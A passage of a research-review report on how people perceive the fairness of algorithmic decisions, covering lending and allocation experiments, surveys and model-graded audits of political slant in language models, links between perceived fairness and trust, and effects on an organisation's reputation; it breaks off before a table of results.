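Their field experiment covered 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. Students entered their preferences for presentation or project topics into an online tool, and the same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. In some courses the lecturer said that an AI would decide. In others the lecturer claimed to be allocating the topics personally, and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. In randomly chosen courses, lecturers also told students that the process was fair. Average fairness ratings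 in the four groups ranged only from 3.66 to 3.79 out of 5. The data were about five times more probable if the stated decision-maker had no effect on ratings than if it had one, and the same was true of the assurance that the process was fair.

Students who considered their topic favourable gave much higher fairness ratings. But the researchers did not control who got a good topic. They asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation was, and feeling fairly treated may have led some students to rate their topic more favourably. The 2025 experiment is better evidence that outcomes change ratings, because the researchers assigned the outcomes at random.

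The label mattered to the crowdworkers but not to the students, possibly because the students never saw the tool make a mistake. Mok and colleagues also found no gap before the first error. The tasks differed too. Matching students to topics is fairly mechanical and has modest consequences. If errors are what set people against algorithms, the label might make no difference for a bank until a newspaper reports a wrongful refusal.

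### Raising the rating without improving the system

Suppose applicants rejected by a bank rate its fairness 2.6 out of 5 on average, and those it approves rate it 4.0. This gap is close to the one Esch and colleagues found for distributive fairness. Applicants see only their own results. The bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups and starts with the approvals from the loan example at the beginning of this report.

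| | Original policy | Moves 15 approvals from B to A | Adds 20 approvals, all in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| Approved in B | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Gap in approval rates | 10 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| Average fairness rating | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.44 |

When the bank moves approvals from one group to the other, the gap quadruples but the average rating stays the same. When it adds approvals in group A alone, the gap triples and the average rating rises. The average depends only on how many people get a loan, not on who gets one. Esch and colleagues warn that deployers who pursue favourable results for the average user may entrench disadvantages for minorities. They add that people who keep getting bad results may stop trusting and using AI systems, and so miss later benefits.

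The bank could also change what it tells people without changing any decision. Kim was refused in all 24 versions of the loan study, yet an explanation raised one kind of fairness rating and a right of appeal raised another. Participants knew nothing about how the bank treated different groups, so a lender that treated groups unfairly could expect much the same improvement. Even an appeals process that never reversed a decision might raise its ratings until applicants found out.

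These experiments don't directly show that explanations make an unfair model seem fair. A direct test would use the same decisions from a model with known disparities and vary only the explanation. The comparison of labels by Mok and colleagues comes closer, because discriminatory assessments were rated as fair as an even-handed model's when they were attributed to a person. An honest explanation could also make a model seem less fair. If a letter names an applicant's postcode as the main reason for a refusal, she may suspect discrimination she would otherwise have missed, so a bank that wanted to look fair would have a reason to mention her debts instead.

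Some attempts to raise fairness ratings don't work. Ratings did not improve when lecturers called the process fair, or when participants in the 2025 allocation experiment received the short summary or the technical account. Specific reasons and a right of appeal were more effective. They also improve how a bank treats people, if the reasons are true and staff take appeals seriously. A bank that introduces them can reasonably report that applicants feel better informed, but not that it treats groups more equally.

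### Safeguards

An evaluator comparing two systems or two messages should first make sure people get the same results under both. Yurrita and colleagues did this by refusing Kim every time, so they learned nothing about applicants who succeed. A bank can do it with the randomised survey of refused applicants described earlier. Asking people how favourable their result was and adjusting for the answer is a weaker substitute, because the answer may depend on how fair the process felt.

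If the results do change, the bank should report ratings separately for approved and refused applicants. In the table, these are 4.0 and 2.6 under all three policies, so the apparent improvement from 3.30 to 3.44 disappears. But approving more people also changes who is refused, and the ratings of refused applicants may change for that reason alone. Breaking the ratings down by group as well would show that B is less satisfied than A, though in this example only because fewer of its members get loans.

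The bank should also publish the message that applicants saw, including any mention of an algorithm or a member of staff, and keep its wording the same from one survey to the next. The bank can record how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often staff change the decision.

None of these steps would reveal a disparity that applicants can't see. To find one, the bank needs to audit the same decisions over the same months and report each group's approval and error rates next to the ratings. If the ratings rise after a new letter but the gap between groups doesn't change, the bank should attribute the rise to the letter and keep working on the model.

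## How is perceived fairness used to evaluate language models?

An auditor can check a bank's loan decisions because each one is a yes or a no, and the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text. If someone asks it whether her country should keep the death penalty, an auditor has no correct answer to check the reply against and no approval rates to compare between groups. The reply can still be unfair, for example by omitting the best argument for one side, giving it half a sentence at the end, or using a condescending tone toward people who believe it.

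Some tasks do allow a comparison between groups. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT to recommend an opening offer in a salary negotiation. They sent each version 98,800 prompts that varied the new employee's gender, university and degree subject. Nobody knows the right salary, but it shouldn't depend on gender. All four versions recommended different salaries for different genders, although the gaps were smaller than those for university or degree subject.

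When a language model chooses between people, an auditor can compute selection rates, as with any hiring software. Rozado (2026) did this and found a gender disparity when the outcome was favourable. Removing the gender field reduced the disparity but did not eliminate it, probably because first names still indicated gender. For layoffs and evictions, the models chose men and women about equally often.

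Researchers can evaluate open-ended answers by counting the arguments in them. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) covers 6,720 answers from eight models on 28 topics. It measures which arguments an answer includes, which it puts first and how far it develops each one. Such counts can reveal a missing argument that readers wouldn't notice if they had never heard it, but the counts can't show whether readers find the answer slanted.

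They also depend on how much room the model has to answer. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a Washington Post test without the newspaper's 30-word limit and finds that 62% of answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Without the rest of the newspaper's instructions, the share was 34%.

### Asking users to judge slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked users to judge the political bias of language models' answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written which. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that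 raters said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model, where a negative score meant a slant towards the Democrats.

| Model | Average slant | Topics leaning Democratic | Topics leaning Republican | Topics with no slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
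| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

An average can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 1 for a Republican slant and 0 for neither. A score of −0.17 could mean that 17% of raters saw a Democratic slant and the rest saw none, or that 50% saw a Democratic slant and 33% a Republican one. Breaking the scores down by party helps tell these cases apart.

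Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but they mostly agreed on its direction. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Sara Harrison, 2025), an article for Stanford's business school, reports that raters from both parties saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although xAI advertises its neutrality. If raters had only been expressing their own politics, Democrats would have had little reason to call so many answers left-leaning.

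On the death penalty question, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters thought it leaned left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree, and raters scored its answer as neutral.

The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and raters found them less biased and of higher quality. Perceived bias fell most among Republicans. But the wording and the coverage of arguments may have changed together, so the result doesn't show which one improved the ratings. If wording alone can improve ratings, a company could make its model seem fairer by adding "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer.

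Neutrality can also be the wrong goal. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and the model left it to each individual to decide. The 30 topics were mostly conflicts of values, so the study is weak evidence of how people would rate an accurate answer to a factual question that one party disputes. All the raters were American, and what looks neutral to them may look slanted to people in other countries.

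### What AI companies measure instead

Surveys on this scale are expensive, and companies that have published political evaluations since late 2025 have mostly used language models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for bias of five kinds:

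- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The first of these is close to interpersonal fairness. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show political bias, but most of those responses aren't about politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the political ones are biased.

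Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model helps both sides of a political issue equally. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two answers in each pair, and the even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs it judges similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

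This method can detect unequal treatment that no ordinary user sees, because each user gets only one half of the pair, but it misses any slant in the answer to a plain question. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their survey with models released by late summer 2025, raters judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, even though Anthropic's test put Grok 4 near the top. The results are compatible because a model may write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request and still take a side when someone asks what the country should do.

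### Do automated graders agree with people?

Both companies used their own models to grade their own models. Anthropic tested its grader against two others on a sample of 250 prompts. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. These figures flatter the graders, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who nearly always say so will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

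κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the test, reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Since the two models agreed 92% of the time, this kappa implies they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

Claude and GPT-5 disagreed about what even-handedness means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer politely avoided the request or made a noticeably more persuasive case for its side, while Claude failed such pairs. This difference affected Llama 4's score most.

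Anthropic adds that human graders reached only 85% agreement in a similar exercise. This seems to mean that the graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. If so, it shows that the models are more consistent than people, but not that models and people reach the same verdicts. OpenAI checked its grader against example answers written to illustrate its own standards, and reports no comparison with human raters.

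The surveys by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are the most direct test of whether a model can judge political bias in place of the public. Hall's essay reports that the models' ratings often differed from Americans' perceptions. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally when instructed to, but couldn't assess bias as the respondents did.

Smaller tests are more encouraging. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares how three model judges and three people rated the political lean of 100 answers. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.63, accounting for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers chose answers from the condition on which the model judges agreed least. But the three people were volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, who may read political text differently from the public.

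People don't fully agree with one another either. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned. Only the first score met the researchers' minimum of 0.67. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a model judge's bias scores differed from a person's about as much as two people's scores differed from each other.

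Model judges that agree well overall can also agree much less on a particular topic. Two model judges in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave the same label to 93.9% of answers, and their scores for political stance correlated at 0.92 overall but only 0.40 on gun control. A company can reasonably use an automated grader to compare versions of a model over thousands of answers, but it should ask people before concluding that they will find a particular answer fair.

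### Prejudiced answers and the people they concern

Political slant divides users by party, and prejudice may affect users differently depending on whether it is directed at their own group. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which people saw exchanges with ChatGPT. Some exchanges were unbiased, while others contained racial or gender disparities in salary, much like the gaps that Geiger and colleagues measured.

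Black Americans and women rated language models as more trustworthy after seeing unbiased exchanges than after seeing prejudiced ones. Their higher trust statistically accounted for their stronger intention to use the models, a link that appeared only in these two groups. White Americans were more likely to intend to use the models when the prejudice confirmed their implicit racial biases, which are associations people may hold without endorsing them. Men responded similarly to answers that matched their implicit gender biases.

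A company that averaged everyone's ratings could therefore miss the harm, and a prejudiced model could even score well if enough of its users shared the prejudice. Petzel and Sowerby asked about trustworthiness and intentions, so their experiments don't show how fair participants found the exchanges or whether they later stopped using ChatGPT. Participants also saw the disparity, whereas a woman who asks for salary advice in private would have to repeat the question with a man's name to discover it.

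### What carries over from decisions about applicants

Applicants tend to rate a decision as fairer when it favours them. The nearest equivalent for a language model is an answer that agrees with the user, and the pattern holds only in part. In Hall's data, Republicans gave Republican-slanted answers higher quality ratings than Democrats did, and the reverse was true of Democratic-slanted answers. But both parties gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Favourability may matter less here because an answer that agrees with a reader about the death penalty gives her nothing comparable to a loan.

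A message about a system can change how people react to it even when the system stays the same, as it can for a bank. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people's judgements of a system to depend partly on what others think of it. An American experiment with 2,144 participants, reported in DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), supports this for political bias. ChatGPT tried to talk participants out of an economic misconception they held. Some had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

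The warning made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see ChatGPT as biased against their side. Among people who saw it, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.20 points among people who saw no message, so ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive. People who saw the warning also wrote more, argued more, were less willing to use AI this way again (by 0.20 standard deviations), and trusted chatbots slightly less (by 0.10). A rating of political bias collected after a week of hostile headlines may therefore reflect the headlines more than the model.

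These studies did not test whether other findings about applicants also hold for chatbot users. Giving a specific reason for refusing a loan raised perceived informational fairness, but a chatbot's explanation of its answer comes from the same model and may carry the same slant. A right of appeal raised perceived procedural fairness, but a user who dislikes an answer can already ask again, and it is unclear whether that feels like an appeal. The slant survey also did not tell some raters that an answer came from a person and others that the same answer came from a model, so it can't show whether people hold a chatbot to a stricter standard than a columnist.

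Researchers could combine the two kinds of evaluation in hiring and lending. Rozado's audit measured which candidates the models chose, but not how fair people thought the choices were. Researchers could show rejected candidates the reasons a language model gave for its choice, ask them to rate how fair the choice was, and compare the ratings with the model's selection rates for each group. The candidates would be judging the model's written explanation as well as its decision.

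## Do people trust systems more when they see them as fair?

*A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, 2018) describes five workshops in which 44 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area discussed algorithms that treat people unfairly. Each workshop lasted five hours, and all were held at a Google office between July and September 2016. The researchers recruited people who were Black, Hispanic or on low incomes because unfair algorithms were likely to affect them, and later interviewed 11 who had seemed especially engaged. Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but most had experienced discrimination elsewhere, for example from the police or in shops.

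Discussion groups in a study by Woodruff and colleagues considered three cases. A newspaper's website showed a man advertisements for high-paying jobs and a woman advertisements for low-wage work. A search box suggested phrases that seemed to stereotype Black men and children as criminals. A restaurant app left out businesses in high-crime neighbourhoods. Participants who had trusted a company felt betrayed, disappointed or angry when its product repeated a prejudice. One, who called Google "my lifeline almost", thought this reliance might be why they found the search suggestions so offensive. The study concludes that how a company handles algorithmic unfairness can substantially affect users' trust, which gives the company a business reason to act.

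Interviews are good at showing how people connect two ideas. Several participants blamed society for the prejudiced suggestions, but most still expected technology companies to do something about them. Some felt that a phrase offered inside the search box looked like the company's own message, which a questionnaire might have missed. But interviews with 44 people can't show how common or strong the reaction is, or whether anyone who felt betrayed used Google less. Participants also knew that Google was involved, and the researchers acknowledge that their term "algorithmic discrimination" may have influenced the answers.

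The interviews are better evidence that unfairness lowers trust than that fairness raises it. The paper's example of increased trust is a participant who was pleased that Google had stopped running payday loan advertisements. However, the interviewer had mentioned the ban earlier, and it changed an advertising policy, not an algorithm. Participants also tended to regard small statistical gaps between groups as natural and harmless. A bank whose approval rates differ by a few percentage points between groups might therefore lose little trust even if applicants knew about the gap.

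### How closely the two ratings go together

Researchers measure the strength of the link by asking the same people to rate fairness and trust. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2021), in *I agree with the decision, but they didn't deserve this*, surveyed 99 students in computing and related fields. The students judged an insurer that priced car cover by driving behaviour, an airline that chose which passenger to move off a full flight, and a lender that divided $50,000 between two applicants. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the process was fair and whether they would trust the system's decision more than a human's. The two ratings correlated at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.79.

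Starke and colleagues, however, report in their review that this study found no correlation between fairness and trust. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test in the study, which found no significant difference between the two ratings, may have misled them. That test compares how high the ratings are, not whether they rise and fall together. Suppose three students rate fairness 1, 3 and 5. If they also rate trust 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfectly positive. If they rate trust 5, 3 and 1, it is perfectly negative. The test finds no difference in either case. *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions* (Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues, 2022), a later article on the same students, describes trust as strongly affected by perceived fairness. The correlation alone doesn't support that causal claim.

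The statement about trust compared software with people, so a student who trusted both equally would have to disagree with it. The low average of 2.48 therefore doesn't show that students distrusted the systems.

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) found even higher correlations in a pilot study of 58 people who read about refused loan applications. Ratings of the decision-maker's trustworthiness correlated at 0.78 with procedural fairness and 0.72 with informational fairness. The study measured trustworthiness rather than trust, and the researchers urge great caution because the sample was so small.

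According to Starke and colleagues, Shin found in a 2020 study and in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (2021) that perceived fairness had a positive effect on trust in an algorithm's recommendations. The 2021 study used a structural equation model, in which the researcher draws arrows between variables and then estimates the strength of each. Starke and colleagues call such analyses causal, but the researcher usually assumes the direction of each arrow. With only two variables, fairness and trust, the model would fit equally well with the arrow reversed. Yurrita and colleagues drew the arrow from trustworthiness to fairness in their study of holiday rentals.

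### Changing the gap between groups

An experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers control what changes. In *Understanding Relations Between Perception of Fairness and Trust in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Zhou, Verma and colleagues, 2021), 20 people, mainly university students, acted as recruiters using shortlisting software. In each of 22 tasks, participants saw a shortlist with a different balance of men and women. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates ranged from zero (eight of ten men and eight of ten women) to 100 percentage points (all five men and none of the ten women). After each task, they answered one question about fairness and six about trust.

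Both ratings fell as the gap grew. The published test statistics imply that the size of the gap accounted for 41% of the variation in fairness ratings and 21% of the variation in trust, after the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to a common range. Trust was less closely tied to the gap, probably because it also depends on other things, such as whether the software picks good candidates.

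Recruiters' trust in the shortlisting software did not differ significantly between gaps of 0, 10, 20 and 30 percentage points in the shares of men and women shortlisted. At 30 points, the software shortlisted four of five men and five of ten women. With so few applicants, a gap this large could easily be due to chance, so recruiters had some reason to ignore it. With only 20 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest drop in trust.

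The experiment shows that a visible gap changes ratings of both fairness and trust, but it doesn't show that perceived fairness changes trust. A recruiter who sees that the software shortlisted every man and no women may decide that it is broken and distrust it for that reason. Zhou and colleagues suggest using perceived fairness to estimate trust when trust is hard to measure, but they don't report how closely the two ratings correlated.

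Their participants always saw the shortlisting figures, so the experiment also can't show whether equal treatment raised trust or unequal treatment lowered it. *Effects of Fairness and Explanation on Trust in Ethical AI* (2022) reports that in a simulated health insurance decision, low fairness reduced trust but high fairness did not increase it. If the same is true of lending, a bank can lose trust by seeming unfair but gain little by improving from acceptable to excellent fairness.

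### People who already mistrust the provider

People's trust in a decision also depends on what they thought of the institution beforehand. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Black and white American crowdworkers and measured their mistrust of the medical system. A week later, participants read otherwise identical descriptions in which they imagined sending photographs of their skin to be checked for cancer by either a physician or an AI. The 187 people in the analysis rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

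| Medical mistrust | Rating | AI | Physician | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fairness | 5.18 | 5.99 | 0.81 |
| Low | Trust | 4.98 | 5.78 | 0.80 |
| High | Fairness | 4.81 | 5.17 | 0.36 |
| High | Trust | 4.66 | 5.01 | 0.35 |

People with low mistrust and people with high mistrust both rated the physician as fairer and more trustworthy than the AI, and within each group the gap in fairness was almost exactly the same size as the gap in trust. The gaps were significant only in the low-mistrust group, and judging by the published standard errors, the contrast between the two groups could be due to chance. The results therefore don't support Lee and Rich's conclusion that people with high mistrust saw the AI and the physician as equally fair and trustworthy.

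The physician's ratings are more informative about cause and effect. Everyone in the physician condition read the same description, but people with high mistrust rated the physician 0.82 points lower for fairness than people with low mistrust. Lee and Rich had measured mistrust a week earlier, so these ratings can't have caused it. Mistrust may therefore make the same decision seem less fair. But the mistrust scale partly measures perceived unfairness, because it asks, among other things, whether doctors give people of the respondent's ethnic group the same care as others.

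Past treatment by doctors could also explain both mistrust and perceived unfairness. Lee and Rich interviewed 21 people, some of them from the experiment. The four with low mistrust all described their experiences with doctors as fairly positive or said little about them. Seven of the 17 with medium or high mistrust described bad experiences, and many of those seven had felt ignored or talked down to. Unfair treatment by one doctor could make a patient mistrust medicine, and that mistrust could then make the next doctor's decision seem unfair.

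### What else could produce the correlation

Most of these studies asked about fairness and trust in the same questionnaire, so people's moods, a general liking for software, or overlapping questions may have inflated the correlation. The result people get also matters, since getting the preferred option raised both perceived fairness and trust in the 929-person allocation experiment by Esch and colleagues.

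A partial correlation estimates how much of the link would remain if everyone's result were equally favourable. With F for fairness, T for trust and O for outcome favourability,

partial r = (r<sub>FT</sub> − r<sub>FO</sub> × r<sub>TO</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>FO</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>TO</sub>²))

Suppose a bank surveys its applicants and finds that fairness and trust correlate at 0.6, and that each correlates at 0.5 with favourability. The partial correlation between fairness and trust, controlling for favourability, is (0.6 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47. Fairness seemed to account for 36% of the variation in trust before this adjustment, but afterwards it accounts for 22% of the variation that favourability leaves unexplained.

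Even 0.47 may be too high. Suppose the bank measured favourability with one noisy question that had a reliability of 0.6. If the fairness and trust ratings were free of error, their true correlations with favourability would be about 0.65, and the 0.47 would fall to 0.31. To explain the whole correlation of 0.6, a single factor would have to correlate at about 0.77 with both ratings. Few studies would find that the result alone has such a strong effect, but an applicant's general opinion of the bank might come close.

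In the pilot study by Schoeffer and colleagues, ratings of procedural fairness and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.78. Differences in the result can't explain this, because every applicant had been refused. Participants who knew more about AI gave higher ratings for both, but adjusting for this knowledge using the published figures lowers the correlation only to 0.74.

Among the students Kasinidou and colleagues surveyed, adjusting for whether they thought the person deserved the outcome cuts the correlation from 0.70 to 0.36. But whether someone deserved an outcome is itself a question of distributive fairness, so the adjustment removes part of what the researchers wanted to study. Analysts have to decide what counts as a rival explanation before they adjust for it. Even a good adjustment doesn't show whether fairness affects trust or the reverse.

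### A design that could separate cause from effect

A bank could estimate how perceived fairness affects trust using the randomised survey described earlier, which covers only refused applicants and so holds the result constant. Suppose the new message, which gives specific reasons, raises average perceived fairness from 3.4 to 4.1 and average trust by 0.35 points. If the message affects trust only by making the decision seem fairer, each point of perceived fairness adds half a point of trust (0.35 ÷ 0.7). Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate.

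Specific reasons may raise trust in ways other than making the decision seem fairer, for example by suggesting that the bank is competent and cares about its customers. The bank could test this with more messages, such as one explaining that the same rules apply to everyone and another offering to correct mistakes. If each message that raises perceived fairness adds about half a point of trust per point of fairness, it becomes more plausible that perceived fairness increases trust. The bank could also try a message about the model's accuracy. If this raises trust without changing perceived fairness, the bank will know that trust can rise for other reasons.

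It would help to ask a random half of each group about fairness and the other half about trust, and then compare group averages. Each person would answer only one of the bank's questions, so a good mood or a wish to seem consistent couldn't create a link between the answers. This doubles the number of people needed, and each group still has to be large enough to give a precise ratio.

To test whether trust affects perceived fairness, the bank could tell randomly chosen applicants something true that makes it seem more trustworthy but has nothing to do with lending, such as how quickly it refunded customers after a billing error. If these applicants see the same refusal as fairer than other applicants do, trust has an effect, though perceived fairness could also affect trust.

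### Accepted and rejected applicants

A recent experiment in *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) randomised both the result and the explanation, but did not measure fairness. Its 483 participants, drawn from a panel chosen to represent Germany's working population, applied for a trainee job at an invented company by solving 24 number and word puzzles online. Each believed that the evaluator was a human recruiter, an algorithm, or a human who made the final decision after an algorithm had guided the applicant through the test. The researchers told some participants that the result had depended on speed, accuracy, the number of vacancies, and performance compared with other applicants.

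The table gives the effect on trust as standardised coefficients, which are on roughly the same scale as correlations. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| | After acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, compared with a human alone | −0.07 | −0.17* |
| Human decision after an algorithm-led test, compared with a human alone | 0.20* | 0.04 |
| Criteria disclosed, compared with no criteria | −0.01 | 0.17* |

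Disclosing the criteria raised trust among rejected applicants, and having a human make the final decision raised it among accepted ones. But the evidence that these effects depend on whether the applicant was accepted is weak. The difference in effect between the two groups had a p-value of 0.099 for disclosure and 0.051 for the human decision, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Moritz attributes the results to people's tendency to credit themselves for success and blame others for failure. Rejected applicants look for a cause outside themselves and want an explanation, while accepted applicants don't need one. This account fits the disclosure result. However, it also led Moritz to predict that involving a human would help more after rejection, and the results tended in the opposite direction.

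Disclosing the criteria is the kind of treatment that raised informational fairness in Kim's loan study, so the rise in trust after rejection is what one would expect if fairness affects trust. But without a fairness rating, it is unclear whether the applicants thought the decision was fairer or just thought the evaluator was more competent.

### The model, the company and what people do

The studies differ in whom or what people were asked to trust. Zhou and colleagues asked about shortlisting software, Schoeffer and colleagues about a decision-maker, and Woodruff and colleagues about companies such as Google. A customer may trust a bank with her savings but not its lending model, or think the model is sound but suspect that the bank will sell her data.

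The two kinds of trust tend to go together. In Moritz's experiment, trust correlated at 0.69 with how attractive the company seemed as an employer. But participants knew almost nothing else about this invented company, so their opinion of its selection test probably affected their view of the company more than it would with a familiar bank. Trust in the company may also depend on whom people blame. In the Google workshops, some participants blamed the people typing prejudiced searches rather than the search engine.

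None of these studies tracked whether people kept using a system they rated as unfair. Most of the hiring studies in Moritz's separate meta-analysis also used hypothetical scenarios. Someone who says she has lost trust in Google may still use it because it is convenient. Job applicants have even less choice because, as Moritz points out, they have to go through whatever selection process the employer uses.

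Continued use is therefore a poor measure of trust when people have no good alternative. A bank could learn more from voluntary actions that make a customer vulnerable, such as giving it access to her account at another bank. It could record how often customers do this after each version of the refusal message and compare those rates with their trust ratings.

Research on medicine gives some reason to expect that trust in a system is linked to behaviour. Lee and Rich cite studies in which people who mistrusted medicine were less likely to seek care, and one in which mistrust led Black Americans to rely more on emergency care than on primary care. These studies concerned doctors and hospitals, not algorithms. Patients who mistrust doctors may also differ in other ways, such as how easily they can get an appointment.

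### When a system doesn't deserve trust

More trust in a system is good only if it is warranted, meaning that the system has the qualities people rely on it to have. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, notes that the wrong level of trust can lead people to misuse a technology or stop using it. For example, an applicant who trusts an unfair lender may accept a wrongful refusal without appealing, while one who distrusts a fair lender may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

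In Moritz's experiment, no algorithm or recruiter evaluated the applicants. The researchers accepted or rejected them at random, so the criteria they disclosed played no part in the decisions. Rejected applicants who read this false explanation still trusted the decision-maker more. A company could gain trust the same way by disclosing plausible criteria that its model doesn't use.

People who did better on the puzzles trusted the decision-maker less, whether or not they got the job. Moritz suggests that strong candidates are more likely to question selection by AI. But a third of the participants thought a human was evaluating them, and everyone got random feedback on each puzzle, half of it negative. People who had solved nearly all the puzzles may have noticed that the feedback was wrong and had good reason to distrust the decision-maker.

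Zhou and colleagues recommend displaying a high level of fairness in a system's interface to increase trust. A company that followed this advice selectively would hide its fairness figures when they were bad, which is when users most need them. Moritz instead recommends calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. A bank could test for calibrated trust by showing people its refusal message with approval and error rates from either a fair model or an unfair one. If trust is equally high in both cases, people are not using the figures, so a high average trust rating is not a good result.

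The business case made by Woodruff and colleagues has a similar weakness. It gives a company more reason to remove offensive search suggestions than to correct a difference in error rates, because users see only the suggestions.

Lee and Rich's interviewees found figures on an AI's training data and performance more persuasive than a general promise of fairness. They were shown several descriptions of the same skin-cancer AI, one of which promised that its developers took fairness into account. People with low mistrust thought this promise added little, because they already assumed the AI would be fair. One woman became more worried, because she hadn't previously considered that it might be unfair. Everyone found the figures at least somewhat reassuring.

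But six Black participants with medium or high mistrust wanted more specific figures and asked how accurate the AI was on darker skin. To answer them, its developers would have to calculate its accuracy separately for each skin tone, which means computing a formal fairness metric.

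## How do people say they would treat an organisation whose system seems unfair?

An applicant who stops trusting her bank can close her account, complain, sue, warn her friends or do nothing. Most of the evidence on what people would do comes from questionnaires, because following customers takes months and requires the organisation's cooperation. People who see a system as less fair say they would treat the organisation behind it worse, but the differences are mostly small or moderate. Consumers seem to blame a company less for an algorithm's mistake than for an employee's.

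### Leaving, protest and reputation

The German student survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues is the most direct test, because it measured reputation with an established scale. Public universities in Germany receive funding based on enrolment, so they compete for applicants and have a financial interest in a good reputation.

In June 2019, 304 students at one large university took part in a laboratory study. They read that committees of people currently decide who gets a place on oversubscribed courses, and that an AI system could instead analyse applicants' data and recommend whom to admit. They then rated both methods from 1 to 5 on one statement about distributive fairness ("The selection of applicants is fair") and one about procedural fairness ("The procedure is unbiased"). The algorithm averaged 3.42 for distributive fairness and 4.16 for procedural fairness, compared with 2.97 and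 2.36 for the committee.

Two of the outcomes come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that dissatisfied customers can either leave or complain, and are more likely to complain where competition is limited. Students imagined that the algorithm had rejected them, then rated four statements about leaving, such as refusing to apply to a university that uses such a system, and four about protest, such as signing a petition. The researchers measured reputation with the RepTrak Pulse, a short scale developed for companies. Students rated whether they had a good feeling about a university that used the system, trusted it, admired it and thought it had a good overall reputation, and the reputation score is the average of those four ratings.

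The table shows how much each outcome changed, in points on a five-point scale, with each additional point of perceived fairness for the algorithm. The figures compare students who were alike in age, gender, type of subject and stage of study, and who gave the human committee the same ratings. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

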